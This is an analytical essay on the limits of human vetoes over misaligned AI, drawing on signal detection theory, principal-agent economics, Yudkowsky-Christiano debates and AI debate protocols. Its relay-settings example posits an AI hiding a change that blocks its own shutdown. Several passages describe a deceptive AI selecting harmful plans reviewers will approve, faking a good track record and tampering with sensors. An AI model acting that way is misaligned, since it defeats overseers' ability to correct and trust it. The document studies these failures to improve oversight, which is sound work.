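# How far human vetoes can protect against misaligned AI when people cannot understand what it proposes

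## What a human veto filters, and what it needs to work

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when something goes wrong. Laws and company policies rely heavily on it. For example, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee AI systems in high-risk uses. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, and they judge it by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe. In the simplest form of oversight, the AI system proposes something and a person approves or refuses it.

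Suppose an AI system that helps run an electricity grid proposes new settings for the protective relays, which cut off faulty lines, at 340 substations. According to the accompanying text, the new settings will prevent a line that falls in a winter storm from causing a regional blackout. A control-room engineer has until the evening to decide whether to approve them. Most proposals of this sort are what they appear to be, but under one rare pattern of demand these settings would also stop the operators from cutting power to the data centre on which the AI system runs. Requiring the engineer's approval protects the public only if she would notice this or would refuse for some other reason.

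An AI system of this kind is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, whether or not it hides this. The engineer is the reviewer, the person who must approve or refuse what an AI system proposes. Her veto is the recognised power to stop a proposal by refusing it. It does not cover a system that can change the relays without her signature, however well she understands relays. Gaube and colleagues point out more generally that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to see that action is needed and have the control to take it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that an overseer must also be motivated, that is, willing to do the job attentively. If the engineer has control and motivation, the remaining requirement is understanding.

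The comprehension gap is the distance between what a reviewer can understand of a proposal and what she must understand to tell whether it is harmful. It depends on both the reviewer and the proposal, so a very capable system may propose something that a schoolchild could check, and a modest one may produce ten thousand lines that nobody can check. Still, the gap tends to follow from what AI systems are built to do. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, observe that the purpose of many AI systems is to reach decisions that are in some respect better than those of human experts. Such decisions can be hard for an expert to check.

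The protective window is the range of AI capability in which a system could do serious harm and human checks would still catch enough of it to matter. Weaker systems can do little serious harm, so it hardly matters how well people check them. Very strong ones might get harmful proposals past any human reviewer. The definition doesn't guarantee that this window exists.

### What there is to understand

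The engineer may fail to understand what the system proposes, why it proposes it, or what the change will cause.

The content is a file of settings for 340 relays, with perhaps a hundred parameters each. She can read any line of it but cannot understand the file as a whole. The reason for the settings is harder to determine, because she has only a paragraph that the AI system produced along with them. That paragraph may be accurate, or it may leave out the part that matters. Many other settings would presumably have handled the storm as well, so a hidden aim would show, if anywhere, in why the system chose these. The consequences also depend on weather, demand and what neighbouring operators do. Even if she knew every setting and was certain of the purpose behind them, she would not know how the grid would respond to a fault during the storm.

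Failing to predict what a proposal will do matters more than failing to understand the reason for it. A reviewer who can reliably predict the consequences of the proposed settings can ignore the reason, because settings that behave well in every condition are safe whatever aim produced them. If she cannot predict the consequences, she has to rely on the reason, and she approves because she trusts the source. Even well-founded trust in the source's aims would rule out only sabotage, and the source could still make an honest mistake.

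Between people, much of this happens through conversation. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a manager can ask a subordinate whether he sees why something matters, hear his answer, and correct him if he has misread her. The two also usually have much in common from long training in the same profession. They argue that none of these channels is reliably available with an AI agent, and that a conversation isn't guaranteed to change the dispositions that produced the proposal. The engineer can ask the system why it chose these settings, but the answer is more text she has to evaluate.

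### The veto as a test

A human veto is useful as a test when it blocks a larger share of harmful proposals than of good ones. The total number of proposals it blocks is a poor guide to this. For example, several reviewers might each judge the same 100 proposals, 5 of which are harmful.

| Reviewer | Refuses of the harmful | Refuses of the good | Harmful ones that pass | Good ones that pass | Harmful share of what passes |
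|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Discerning | 80% | 10% | 1 | 85.5 | 1.2% |
| Equally discerning, stricter | 95% | 32% | 0.25 | 65 | 0.4% |
| Undiscerning | 10% | 10% | 4.5 | 85.5 | 5% |
| Misled | 5% | 10% | 4.75 | 85.5 | 5.3% |

The undiscerning reviewer refuses ten proposals in a hundred, but the ones she approves still have a 5% chance of being harmful, the same as with no review. The last column is based on the odds that an approved proposal is harmful. These equal the odds before review, here 5 to 95, multiplied by the share of harmful proposals the reviewer approves and divided by the share of good ones she approves. Review therefore multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, for the discerning reviewer and by 1 for the undiscerning one.

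Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, brought signal detection theory to this problem, a method from psychology for measuring how well an observer picks out a signal from noise. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use it to analyse people who accept or reject an AI system's recommendations. Its use is that it separates two things which a refusal rate mixes up. One is the ability to tell good advice from bad, written d′. The other is the general readiness to accept, written c, with negative values for people who accept easily. Let H be the share of good proposals that the reviewer approves and F the share of harmful ones, and let z be the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on the bell curve. Then

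d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The discerning reviewer has a d′ of about 2.1. Her stricter colleague has the same d′ and a higher c. He stops nearly all the harm but also rejects a third of the good work. The undiscerning reviewer has a d′ of zero, so changing c doesn't help her. Whether she refuses a tenth of all proposals or nine tenths, 5% of what she approves is harmful. Urging people to be more sceptical raises c but not d′, which Berger and colleagues found too low in the people they studied.

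The misled reviewer's d′ is negative, about −0.4. If an AI system only makes mistakes, they have no particular tendency to look better than its sound work. But a misaligned system with a good model of what the reviewer looks for can give its harmful proposals the features that pass. Her standards then lead her to approve polished harmful proposals and refuse clumsy good ones. If she had refused the same number of proposals at random, she would have stopped about twice as many harmful ones.

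Even the discerning reviewer lets through, on average, one harmful proposal among the hundred she reviews. If she has a 20% chance of missing each of the five harmful proposals, independently of the others, the probability that at least one passes is about 67%. Her veto is a useful filter where people can notice and repair the damage, but it is weak protection where a single harmful change to the grid could be irreversible.

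### The right to decide and control over the decision

A reviewer who cannot tell good proposals from bad ones can still refuse any of them. Economists have studied this situation in firms for decades. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a board, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the company's divisions propose.

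Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who looks for projects and recommends one. The principal's best project would bring her a profit B. With probability E she learns what the projects are worth, and with probability e the agent does. A number α, the congruence of their interests, gives the fraction of B that she can expect from the project the agent likes best. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If she is not and the agent is, she approves his. Her expected payoff is therefore

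E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E),

where g(E) is what it costs her to become informed.

If the human has a 20% chance of being informed about the options (E = 0.2) and the agent has a 90% chance (e = 0.9), she decides in 20 cases out of 100. In 72, only the agent is informed, and she approves its choice. In the remaining 8, neither is informed and nothing happens. When she approves the agent's choice in those 72 cases, she is relying on its interests agreeing with hers, so what she gets depends entirely on how closely they agree (α).

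Aghion and Tirole also give a formula for the principal's payoff if she gives away the right to decide. If E and e are the same in both cases, keeping the right is worth E·e·(1 − α)·B more to her. Keeping it makes a difference only when both sides are informed and they disagree. As E falls to zero the difference vanishes, so in this model a principal who understands nothing does just as well by handing over the decision as by keeping her veto.

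She chooses how much effort to put into understanding. A little more checking benefits her by (1 − αe)·B, where e is the probability that the agent is informed. With α at 0.9, that benefit is 0.73B if the agent is informed 30% of the time and 0.19B if he is informed 90% of the time. The better informed he is, the less she gains from checking, so she may check less without being lazy or negligent. Berger and colleagues reach a similar result using signal detection theory. They find that when an AI system is more accurate than the person, and the person discriminates poorly, accepting more of its advice raises accuracy.

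Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to companies that use AI for decision support. A system that supplies the options and frames the trade-offs between them can gain real authority even while managers keep the formal sign-off. The engineer is worse off than a manager with a list, because she sees only one set of relay settings. She can refuse those settings, but a veto doesn't let her choose a better option that nobody proposed.

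### When handing over is safe, and what changes with AI

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a principal should delegate a decision to a better-informed agent, rather than hear his advice and decide herself, as long as the conflict between their interests is not too large relative to her uncertainty about the situation. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication*, disputes this. In his model, a veto is better than delegation at any feasible level of conflict if it leads the agent to drop low-quality proposals he would otherwise have carried out, and if such proposals are likely enough. The table of 100 proposals leaves out this benefit because a deterred proposal never reaches the reviewer. But deterrence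 seems to require that the agent expects the reviewer to recognise a bad proposal.

*Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) has the model closest to a plain yes or no. An agent has private evidence about whether a project is good, and a bias towards acceptance. If the bias is small, or if projects are usually good enough to accept without evidence, an uninformed principal follows every recommendation, and the outcome is the same as if she had handed over the decision. If the bias is large and the odds of a good project are poor, she refuses everything. A principal with some evidence of her own does better. She overrides the agent when her evidence is very strong either way and follows him otherwise.

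These results are reassuring about trust in well-informed subordinates, but how far they apply to AI depends on what the economists assumed about the agent. Aghion and Tirole keep α above zero, and a footnote explains that the uninformed principal's authority becomes "entirely ineffective" because she is never worse off with the agent's project than with none. In the model of Garfagnini and colleagues, a bad project harms the agent exactly as much as the principal, so he is too eager but never wants the harm. In each of these models, the principal also knows how far the agent's interests depart from hers. A misaligned AI may break all three assumptions. The engineer does not know its α, which could be 0.99, or could be negative for the one proposal in a thousand that touches the data centre. Rubber-stamping was the best policy in the models because the worst case was a second-best project,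 and the engineer has no such guarantee.

The same footnote describes a more hopeful case, in which one of the projects would make a loss. The uninformed principal can use her authority to extract information, by refusing to approve anything until the agent has shown her that his project is not that one. This works for what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which the other party can verify at no cost once she has it. She cannot verify soft information, only decide whether to believe it. A stability proof for the relay settings is hard information only if the reviewer can follow it. If the comprehension gap is too wide for that, she can only decide whether to believe the proof, as with any other assurance from the system that produced the settings.

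Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that it is unrealistic in the case of AI to assume, as Aghion and Tirole and later Dessein do, that the principal knows the agent's bias. The paper's framework treats the principal as uncertain about the agent's accuracy, its aims, and its "reach" (the range of actions open to it).

Whether it is rational for a person to delegate to an agent depends largely on how broadly she delegates. If they share the same aims, letting the agent make any decision at all is rational only under "total trust": whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she must come to expect at least t as well. If their aims may differ, the condition is stricter and comes close to perfect alignment: if she knew everything the agent believes and values, and then preferred one act to another,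 the agent would have to prefer it too.

The demands are lower for a limited class of decisions, and one of the paper's examples shows the trade-off between an adviser's information and his misalignment. Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal chances, or leave it shut and get 0. Opening it every time brings her 2 on average. Bob learns one value that is not in the box. If he shared her aims and decided for her, she would average 2.33. But half the time Bob values each of the box's possible payoffs at 4 more than she does, and half the time at 3 less, so his decisions bring her only 1.92. His information would raise her average by a third of a point, but his misalignment lowers it by slightly more, so she does better opening the box every time. Letting Bob decide would help her if he were sufficiently better informed or less misaligned.

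Bob's reach, meaning the options open to him, can outweigh both considerations. If his worst option is better for Alice than her own best option, she gains by delegating to him even if he tries to hurt her. But greater reach can also give him options far worse for her than any she had. An AI system that controls 340 substations at once has a reach that no single engineer ever had, and delegating to it could leave people better or worse off.

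Herrmann and colleagues describe a principal who learns from experience by repeatedly choosing whether to delegate and tracking the results. She settles on the right policy in their preliminary simulations, but they add that trial and error helps less as the stakes rise. The engineer can compare a thousand of the system's demand forecasts with actual demand, but she has no such record for a fault that appears once, in a storm. For such cases, a 2000 finding by Ottaviani, reported by Garfagnini and colleagues, offers at least partial guidance. In the standard model of strategic advice, uncertainty about the agent's bias is a reason for the principal to take the agent's advice but make the decision herself.

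### Refusing what one does not understand

A reviewer who cannot tell good proposals from harmful ones can still prevent harm by refusing everything. If 5 in every 100 proposals are harmful, this blocks all 5, along with the 95 good ones. Under the rule that Garfagnini and colleagues use for a principal with no other information, she should accept a proposal only if the chance that it is good is at least R_B/(R_G + R_B), where R_G is the gain from a good proposal and R_B is the loss from a bad one. When 95 in 100 are good, she should therefore refuse everything if the loss is more than 19 times the gain. The loss from a regional blackout may well exceed that when the gain is a modest improvement in relay settings.

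A milder policy is to approve the proposals the reviewer understands and refuse the rest. Little is lost while she can understand most of the worthwhile proposals, but the loss grows as more of them become too hard for her to follow. Park's point about options applies here too, because a system that depends on approval may learn to propose only what its reviewer can follow, and she would not know what it had left out.

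Refusal is not always the cautious choice. Aghion and Tirole, like Garfagnini and colleagues, set the value of doing nothing at zero in their models. But if the engineer refuses the proposal, she faces the storm with the old settings, and she may understand that risk no better than she understands the proposal.

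## The case that people cannot check the plans of a much more capable AI

With a month and a team of colleagues, the engineer could probably make sense of the relay settings. On the most pessimistic view of human vetoes, extra time and colleagues stop helping once an AI is much more capable than the people who review its plans. The best-known statement of this view is *AGI Ruin* (2022), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can do.

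Points 28 to 31 and point 36 of the list bear on human review. Their core is this argument:

1. A much more capable AI searches among options that people never consider, so a reviewer can't go through the possibilities it examined.
2. Its plan takes effect in the real world, which people only partly understand. Whether the plan is good depends on those effects, and nobody can read them off the plan itself.
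3. People want the AI's help with things they can't already do. A plan they could not have made relies on something they don't know, if only the fact that these actions lead to that result.
4. People who lack the knowledge behind a plan can't work out everything it will do.
5. They therefore can't tell by inspecting the plan whether it is safe to carry out.

Yudkowsky expects people to fail at the alignment problem because a mistake with a dangerous enough system would leave them no chance to try again. He doesn't claim that the problem is insoluble in principle, or that people would fail if they had a century and could retry after every mistake. He also sets a strict standard for checking, which is that people must foresee every effect of an AI's actions. He argues that they can do this only if the AI is much weaker than they are in that domain, because they couldn't do it even for an equally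 clever person who was trying to fool them.

### The air conditioner

Yudkowsky illustrates missing knowledge with an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century could see a complete and correct design and still not understand why the air comes out cold. The machine compresses a refrigerant gas, which heats it, releases that heat outdoors, and then lets the refrigerant expand, which cools it enough to chill a room. A medieval reader could trace every pipe on the drawing but wouldn't know how temperature depends on pressure or that electricity can drive a compressor.

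An earlier version of the example, in Yudkowsky's *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), is set in the eleventh century and adds the condition that nobody runs the machine or explains how it works. This condition matters a great deal, because if someone switched the machine on, the reader would feel the cold within minutes, and after some physics lessons he could probably follow the drawing. The example shows that a full description of a plan may not be enough for people to understand it, but leaves open whether they could understand it with a trial or a lesson.

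This example also shows a failure to recognise a good plan. A reader who sees no reason why the machine should work can refuse it, and he loses only the cool air. The worse problem for a veto is that the machine might also do something he doesn't expect. Suppose the designer fills it with sulphur dioxide, a poisonous gas that manufacturers used in early refrigerators. The reader could not see the danger from the drawing, and a trial would not reveal it until a pipe leaked. Trials are good at showing whether a machine does what its designer promised, but much worse at showing whether it will do something else later.

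*AGI Ruin* mainly uses the human mind as its example. People understand their own brains poorly, as optical illusions and hypnosis suggest, so an AI might influence an operator by a method she wouldn't understand even if she saw it used. On this view, an engineer who reads a paragraph the AI wrote for her is already taking a risk. Yudkowsky contrasts this with tic-tac-toe, where even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies. How well people can check a plan therefore depends on the domain as well as on the AI. Checking the settings of a single relay is closer to tic-tac-toe than checking a plan to change public opinion is.

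### Errors that the AI selects to pass

Reviewers already approve expert work that they don't fully understand, and some of it contains errors. An engineer who miscalculates a relay setting isn't trying to get the error past an inspector. But a misaligned AI that can predict the inspector's verdict can discard every harmful plan she would refuse and submit a harmful one she would approve.

Suppose a reviewer would refuse 95 out of 100 harmful plans picked at random. If an AI draws up 20 harmful plans, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one would pass is 64%. With 100 plans it is over 99%. If the AI can also tell which plan would pass, it can submit only that one, and her 95% refusal rate gives almost no protection. Real plans are not independent, and a reviewer who always refuses a certain kind of change will block it however many variants the AI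 tries. Still, a detection rate measured on honest mistakes can badly overstate how often she would catch deliberate harm.

Training can have a similar effect even if the AI does not intend to deceive. Developers who reward an AI for proposals that people approve also reward the flawed proposals that people approve by mistake. Yudkowsky points out that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so an AI that learns their judgements well will learn the errors too.

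A good track record doesn't establish that an AI's plans are safe either. According to point 31, an AI that understands its situation can choose its visible behaviour to mislead people about its aims and abilities. The system may have made a thousand accurate demand forecasts only because accuracy has served its aims so far.

### Explanations that nobody can follow

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that making an AI explain itself can't, even in principle, let people check some of its decisions. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both "100% accurate" and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation.

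His simplest case is a neural network that approves or refuses loans based on a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists every fact and every weight in the network is accurate but useless to a person. One that gives only the two most important facts is easy to follow but leaves out the other 98, which also contributed and might have changed the result.

Yampolskiy generalises this by comparing explaining a decision to compressing a file. A useful explanation must be simpler than the complete model but keep everything relevant to the decision. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits and only 2^N − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten all of them without losing information. He concludes that some decisions have no explanation that is both shorter and complete. A further argument treats decisions as mathematical conjectures and explanations as proofs. Since Gödel showed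 that some true statements have no proof within a given formal system, some decisions would have no explanation.

These arguments prove less about vetoes than they might seem to. The compression argument shows that some possible decisions cannot be shortened, but not that useful plans are among them. The Gödel argument would apply equally to human decisions, so it has little to do with the gap in ability between people and AI. Yampolskiy also grants that his translation of decisions into conjectures may not preserve what the decisions are about.

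A reviewer rarely needs a complete explanation of an AI system. A bank official who wants to know whether a loan system uses applicants' age can change the age on a thousand applications and count how many decisions change, without understanding the system's neural network.

Yampolskiy's argument is stronger when he writes about human limits. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion. He accepts that understanding an idea takes less intelligence than creating it, but thinks both could require more than the cleverest human has. How soon AI plans reach that point is an empirical question, and he offers no measurements.

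There is some evidence that people can learn from a system that is better than they are. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 study, examined AlphaZero, an AI system that taught itself to play chess at a superhuman level. The researchers extracted concepts from its internal representations and kept those that were absent from human games and that they could teach to another AI. Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four did better afterwards.

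This result counts against the idea that people can never understand superhuman knowledge. But the study had only four participants, all exceptional players, and chess has fixed rules and a clear result. AlphaZero also had no reason to hide anything. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could produce believable false explanations tailored to the reader, and lessons from such a system might leave a reviewer worse off than no lessons.

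He also mentions, but rejects, the option of limiting an AI to decisions it can explain. He objects that these would not always be the best decisions, and that settling for worse ones could be unsafe. People might still reasonably accept these drawbacks if the alternative were to approve plans nobody understands.

### What a reviewer has to rule out

Yudkowsky starts from the claim that people can't foresee all the results of a plan and concludes that they can't check any plan powerful enough to save the world. These are different claims. Nobody foresees every consequence of a major technology. Engineers who understood air conditioners very well, for example, filled them with chlorofluorocarbons for decades before chemists worked out in the 1970s that these gases damage the ozone layer. But inspections still prevent many disasters, even though inspectors can't foresee everything.

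A reviewer needs to rule out unacceptable harm, which is a smaller task than predicting every effect of a plan. If the engineer knows that operators must always be able to cut power to the data centre, she can test the new relay settings for that without knowing how they will affect every household. The plan may also supply knowledge she lacked. Yampolskiy's own example is a chess program that justifies sacrificing its queen by showing a forced checkmate in twelve moves. A player who could never have found the combination may still be able to check it.

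This reply seems strong against an honest but fallible AI, but it is weaker against a deceptive one because the engineer can test only for the dangers she has thought of. If her tests cover nine tenths of the ways settings could be harmful, they may catch about nine tenths of accidental harm, but a deceptive AI that knows her tests will look for harmful settings in the remaining tenth. The argument therefore gives a good reason to distrust checks on a capable, deceptive AI acting in a domain people understand poorly, particularly when one failure would be irreversible. It doesn't show that useful plans are uncheckable in general.

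*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) reports how eight members of Google DeepMind's alignment team rated Yudkowsky's points. They largely agreed that an AI would search options people can't foresee and that human flaws make it hard to contain. One strongly agreed that people can't judge an output by its distant consequences, while another thought people might be able to judge the reasoning behind it instead. Yudkowsky's claim that people can't check any sufficiently powerful output was among the most controversial. Those who rejected it held either that checking an output is easier than producing it or that he was wrong to assume a single decisive act. The sample is small and comes from one team, but the ratings suggest that someone can accept most of his premises without accepting his conclusion.

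### How much depends on one decisive act

Yudkowsky believes that the developers of a safe AI would have to use it for a "pivotal" act, a single large task that stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is destroying all the GPUs, the chips that run AI. He doesn't recommend this and uses it only to indicate how powerful the act would have to be. A plan on that scale would be far beyond what people could devise, and they couldn't test it first. They also couldn't approve only the parts they understood, because carrying out part of the plan might achieve nothing.

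Without this premise, developers could ask for many smaller pieces of work, test them separately, and reject the ones they can't follow. People could repair some of the harm that got through. Yudkowsky answers that weak systems are safe only because they accomplish little, and that a less careful developer would build a dangerous one a few months later. His case against checkable plans therefore depends partly on a political forecast that companies and governments won't restrain one another without an extraordinary intervention. Several of the DeepMind researchers doubted this forecast and thought that people, perhaps with help from limited AI systems, might agree on stronger restrictions.

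Paul Christiano, then at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided and argues that AI could lower the danger gradually, by advancing research on how to align AI with human aims and by demonstrating the risk convincingly. He also considers Yudkowsky's claim that people couldn't check such contributions "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". His reason is that checking is much easier than producing in nearly every area of research and development, though others dispute this.

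Christiano also challenges more directly the premise that useful plans rely on facts people lack. AI systems are fast and cheap, so they might transform research well before they understand the world better than people do. If an AI does a year of a laboratory's work in a week, the laboratory's staff may still be able to follow its whole plan. Christiano also doubts that AI will be able to manipulate people by the time it can do superhuman research, because he expects developers to train it mostly for research. These are forecasts too, and he says that he gives no argument for most of his disagreements.

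Christiano doesn't think human understanding will suffice indefinitely. He lists difficulties that he regards as at least as serious as those Yudkowsky raises. An AI might tamper with the sensors that people rely on, in ways they couldn't recognise even after studying its proposed actions for a very long time. It might also take many years for a bad action to have consequences that people could understand. Both men expect AI eventually to be far beyond human review, but they disagree about how much useful and checkable work it could do before then.

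Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deny that this earlier work would be enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that an AI of merely human ability couldn't solve the alignment problem, and that people couldn't trust one clever enough to solve it. Critics reply that many copies of a trustworthy AI of ordinary research ability might solve it together. The two sides then disagree about whether developers can make even that AI trustworthy.

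### Whether supervising AIs can judge unfamiliar plans

If people can't judge a plan alone, other AI systems might help them. Christiano defended this idea in December 2022 in a written discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. In his simplified proposal, people evaluate a random sample of a planning AI's decisions with help from a supervising AI, and training then favours decisions that score well. If the evaluations are good enough, an action should earn a low reward whenever the planning AI correctly predicts that people would reject it on reflection.

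Alfour objected that the most important plans would be unlike anything in training, since nobody can safely carry out world-changing plans for practice. In his example, people and a supervising AI can together judge plans that reach one day ahead. The planning AI then learns to plan years ahead and proposes a harmful plan, which the supervisors approve.

Christiano asked how the planning AI could have learned the effects of plans that take years without carrying them out, and why the supervising AI couldn't learn them in the same way. In his design, the two are outputs of one neural network and draw on the same data. One proposes plans and the other answers questions about their effects. If the planner consults a calculator, both can use the result. The supervisor's answers should then be at least as accurate as the predictions implicit in the planner's proposals.

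This is a good answer to the objection as Alfour first put it. An unfamiliar plan is unfamiliar to the planner as well, so novelty alone doesn't explain why one half of the network would succeed and the other fail. But sharing the planner's knowledge doesn't guarantee that the supervisor will answer honestly. Christiano said his own work concerned cases in which the planner implicitly understands a consequence but the supervisor doesn't use that knowledge when it answers. The supervisor's training also depends on human judgements of accuracy. If people mistake a convincing answer for a true one, training can reward the convincing answer, so the supervisor's reliability still depends on what people can check.

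Alfour then changed the objection, arguing that a planning AI might come to rely on notes, tools and successor systems until much of the thinking took place outside the network that the supervisor could draw on. Christiano called this buck-passing, because anyone who says that an aligned AI would build a misaligned successor still has to explain why it couldn't align that successor. Alfour compared the process to human culture, in which writing and institutions changed what people pursued, and he expected AI to change much faster. Christiano replied that AI would also get faster at dealing with such changes.

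They didn't settle the question, but Christiano accepted in principle that an AI system with something as simple as pencil and paper could end up deliberately disempowering everyone without representing that fact anywhere inside itself. A long chain of successors also requires each handover to be very reliable. If each successor had a 98% chance of keeping its predecessor's aims, the chance that the original aims would survive twenty handovers would be about 67%.

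### What this view predicts about the protective window

Yudkowsky argues that people can foresee all the effects of an AI's actions only in domains where it is much weaker than they are, and that an AI this weak can't do what he thinks is necessary to prevent catastrophe. In his view, once an AI is capable enough to do it, people can no longer tell its safe plans from its harmful ones. People may catch many bad proposals from earlier systems, but on this view that gives them little reason to trust their checks on later ones.

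A milder version of the argument, which drops the decisive act, holds that people could safely use AI for work they can test and correct, but that this period might be short. Even Christiano thinks AI could go from doing a tiny share of intellectual work to doing a large majority of it within a few years.

Experiments with honest AI systems can do little to refute either version. Better evidence would come from systems that outperform their reviewers and try to get harmful work approved. If reviewers still caught most of that work, and kept doing so as the systems improved, the window in which human review works would be wider than this view implies.

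## The case that the right procedure lets people check far more than they could produce

The engineer might not need to understand the settings of all 340 substations if someone could show her the one that would do harm. Jan Leike makes this point about software in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other alignment researchers. If an AI system writes an entire code base, people will miss some of its bugs. But if a second system reports that a particular line goes wrong on a particular input, a person can check the report by trying that input and looking at the line.

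Like Christiano, Leike thinks checking work is generally easier than producing it. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and people can choose between phones they couldn't build. He grants some exceptions, such as cryptography, where encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption. He also notes that, in his own example, a person can confirm a bug the second system reports, but the system may not find every bug. If it misses the harmful line, or finds it but doesn't report it, the reviewer is no better off.

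He imagines extending this help in levels. People train an assistant on tasks they can judge alone, use it to judge harder tasks, train a better assistant on those, and so on. It is hard to know when to trust the assistant, because above the first level it does work that people can't check directly. An AI system might also become better than its trainers at recognising which tasks they can't judge, and behave badly only on those.

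### How a debate works

The idea of debate is to reward a second AI system for finding the flaw. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the basic game:

1. Two AI systems see the same question, which could be whether to approve a proposal.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
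5. One side's gain is the other's loss, and training rewards each of them for winning.

In the paper's example, a judge is deciding where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the judge had stopped listening after Alice's objection, she would have ruled out Bali for a bad reason, so the exchange continues until one side has nothing to add that would change her mind.

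The full case for either place would also cover beaches, prices and the time of year. The judge hears only one line of argument, but if each side has made its best available reply at every turn, that line is evidence about the arguments left out. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A beginner can't assess a superhuman program's move, but she can let two copies of the program play out the game and count the score.

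Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. In their small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that was given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy was 59.4% without debate and 88.9% when two debaters competed to convince it. Neither debater could fake a pixel, which presumably helped the honest one.

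Debate is mainly a training method. Once a system has learned to win by being honest, it can answer questions without a debate. To use debate for a veto, people would hold one over each important proposal, with someone like the engineer as the judge.

### What an ideal debate can decide

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program, H, to work out how far debate could extend the range of questions a judge can decide. The number of steps H takes may grow as a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square, but may not double with each added symbol. The problems that programs with this limit can solve alone make up a class called P.

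If one AI system also gives H some evidence x, H can settle the problems in NP, where every "yes" answer has evidence that is quick to check. Finding a school timetable without clashes may take very long, but checking a finished one is easy. For a question q, the answer is yes if

∃x H(q, x),

meaning that there is some x that H accepts. This works less well for a "no", because a single advocate usually has no short way to prove that a clash-free timetable doesn't exist.

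With a second debater, Alice can make a claim x and Bob can look for a reply y that defeats it. Her claim stands if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

that is, if H still accepts it whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another layer. If the number of turns may grow like a power of the question's length, perfect debaters can lead H to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding who would win a turn-limited game of Go from a given position. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

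The theorem assumes perfect play, which may require unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only", but the method behind them can be applied to an ordinary computation.

Suppose the AI system in the control room defends its relay settings with a million-step simulation of the storm that ends with the grid stable. The engineer can check any single step by working out how the grid should change from one moment to the next, but she can't check a million. Alice defends the simulation and Bob disputes it. Alice states the condition of the grid at the end and at step 500,000. If the end result is false, there is an error in the first half if the midpoint is also false, and in the second half if the midpoint is right. Bob says which half contains an error, Alice states the condition in the middle of that half, and they continue in the same way.

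Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, about 20 such questions narrow a million steps to one. If Bob has always chosen the stretch with a true beginning and a false end, the remaining step must be wrong, and the engineer can see the error. If Alice told the truth throughout, every step is right, and Bob cannot win whichever stretch he chooses. In either case, the engineer checks only one of the million steps and does not need to understand the simulation as a whole.

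However, Bob has to know whether each midpoint is right, so he must be able to run the simulation himself. Irving and colleagues point out that the method also fails for simulations that involve chance. And it only establishes that Alice ran the simulation correctly, while the real grid may behave differently.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure how little the judge has to look at. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (binary digits) that a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. In one of their procedures, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob gives the number of a step he thinks is wrong. For a computation made of s elementary operations, the judge needs at most

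log₂(s) + 3

bits. She reads the number of the disputed operation, its claimed result and its two inputs. With a million operations that comes to about 23 bits.

They also prove that if an efficient debate can decide a problem, the judge needs to inspect only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. This result again assumes all-powerful debaters, and it doesn't count the time a person needs to understand those bits. Checking one elementary operation takes seconds, but judging one step of an argument about grid stability could take the engineer a week.

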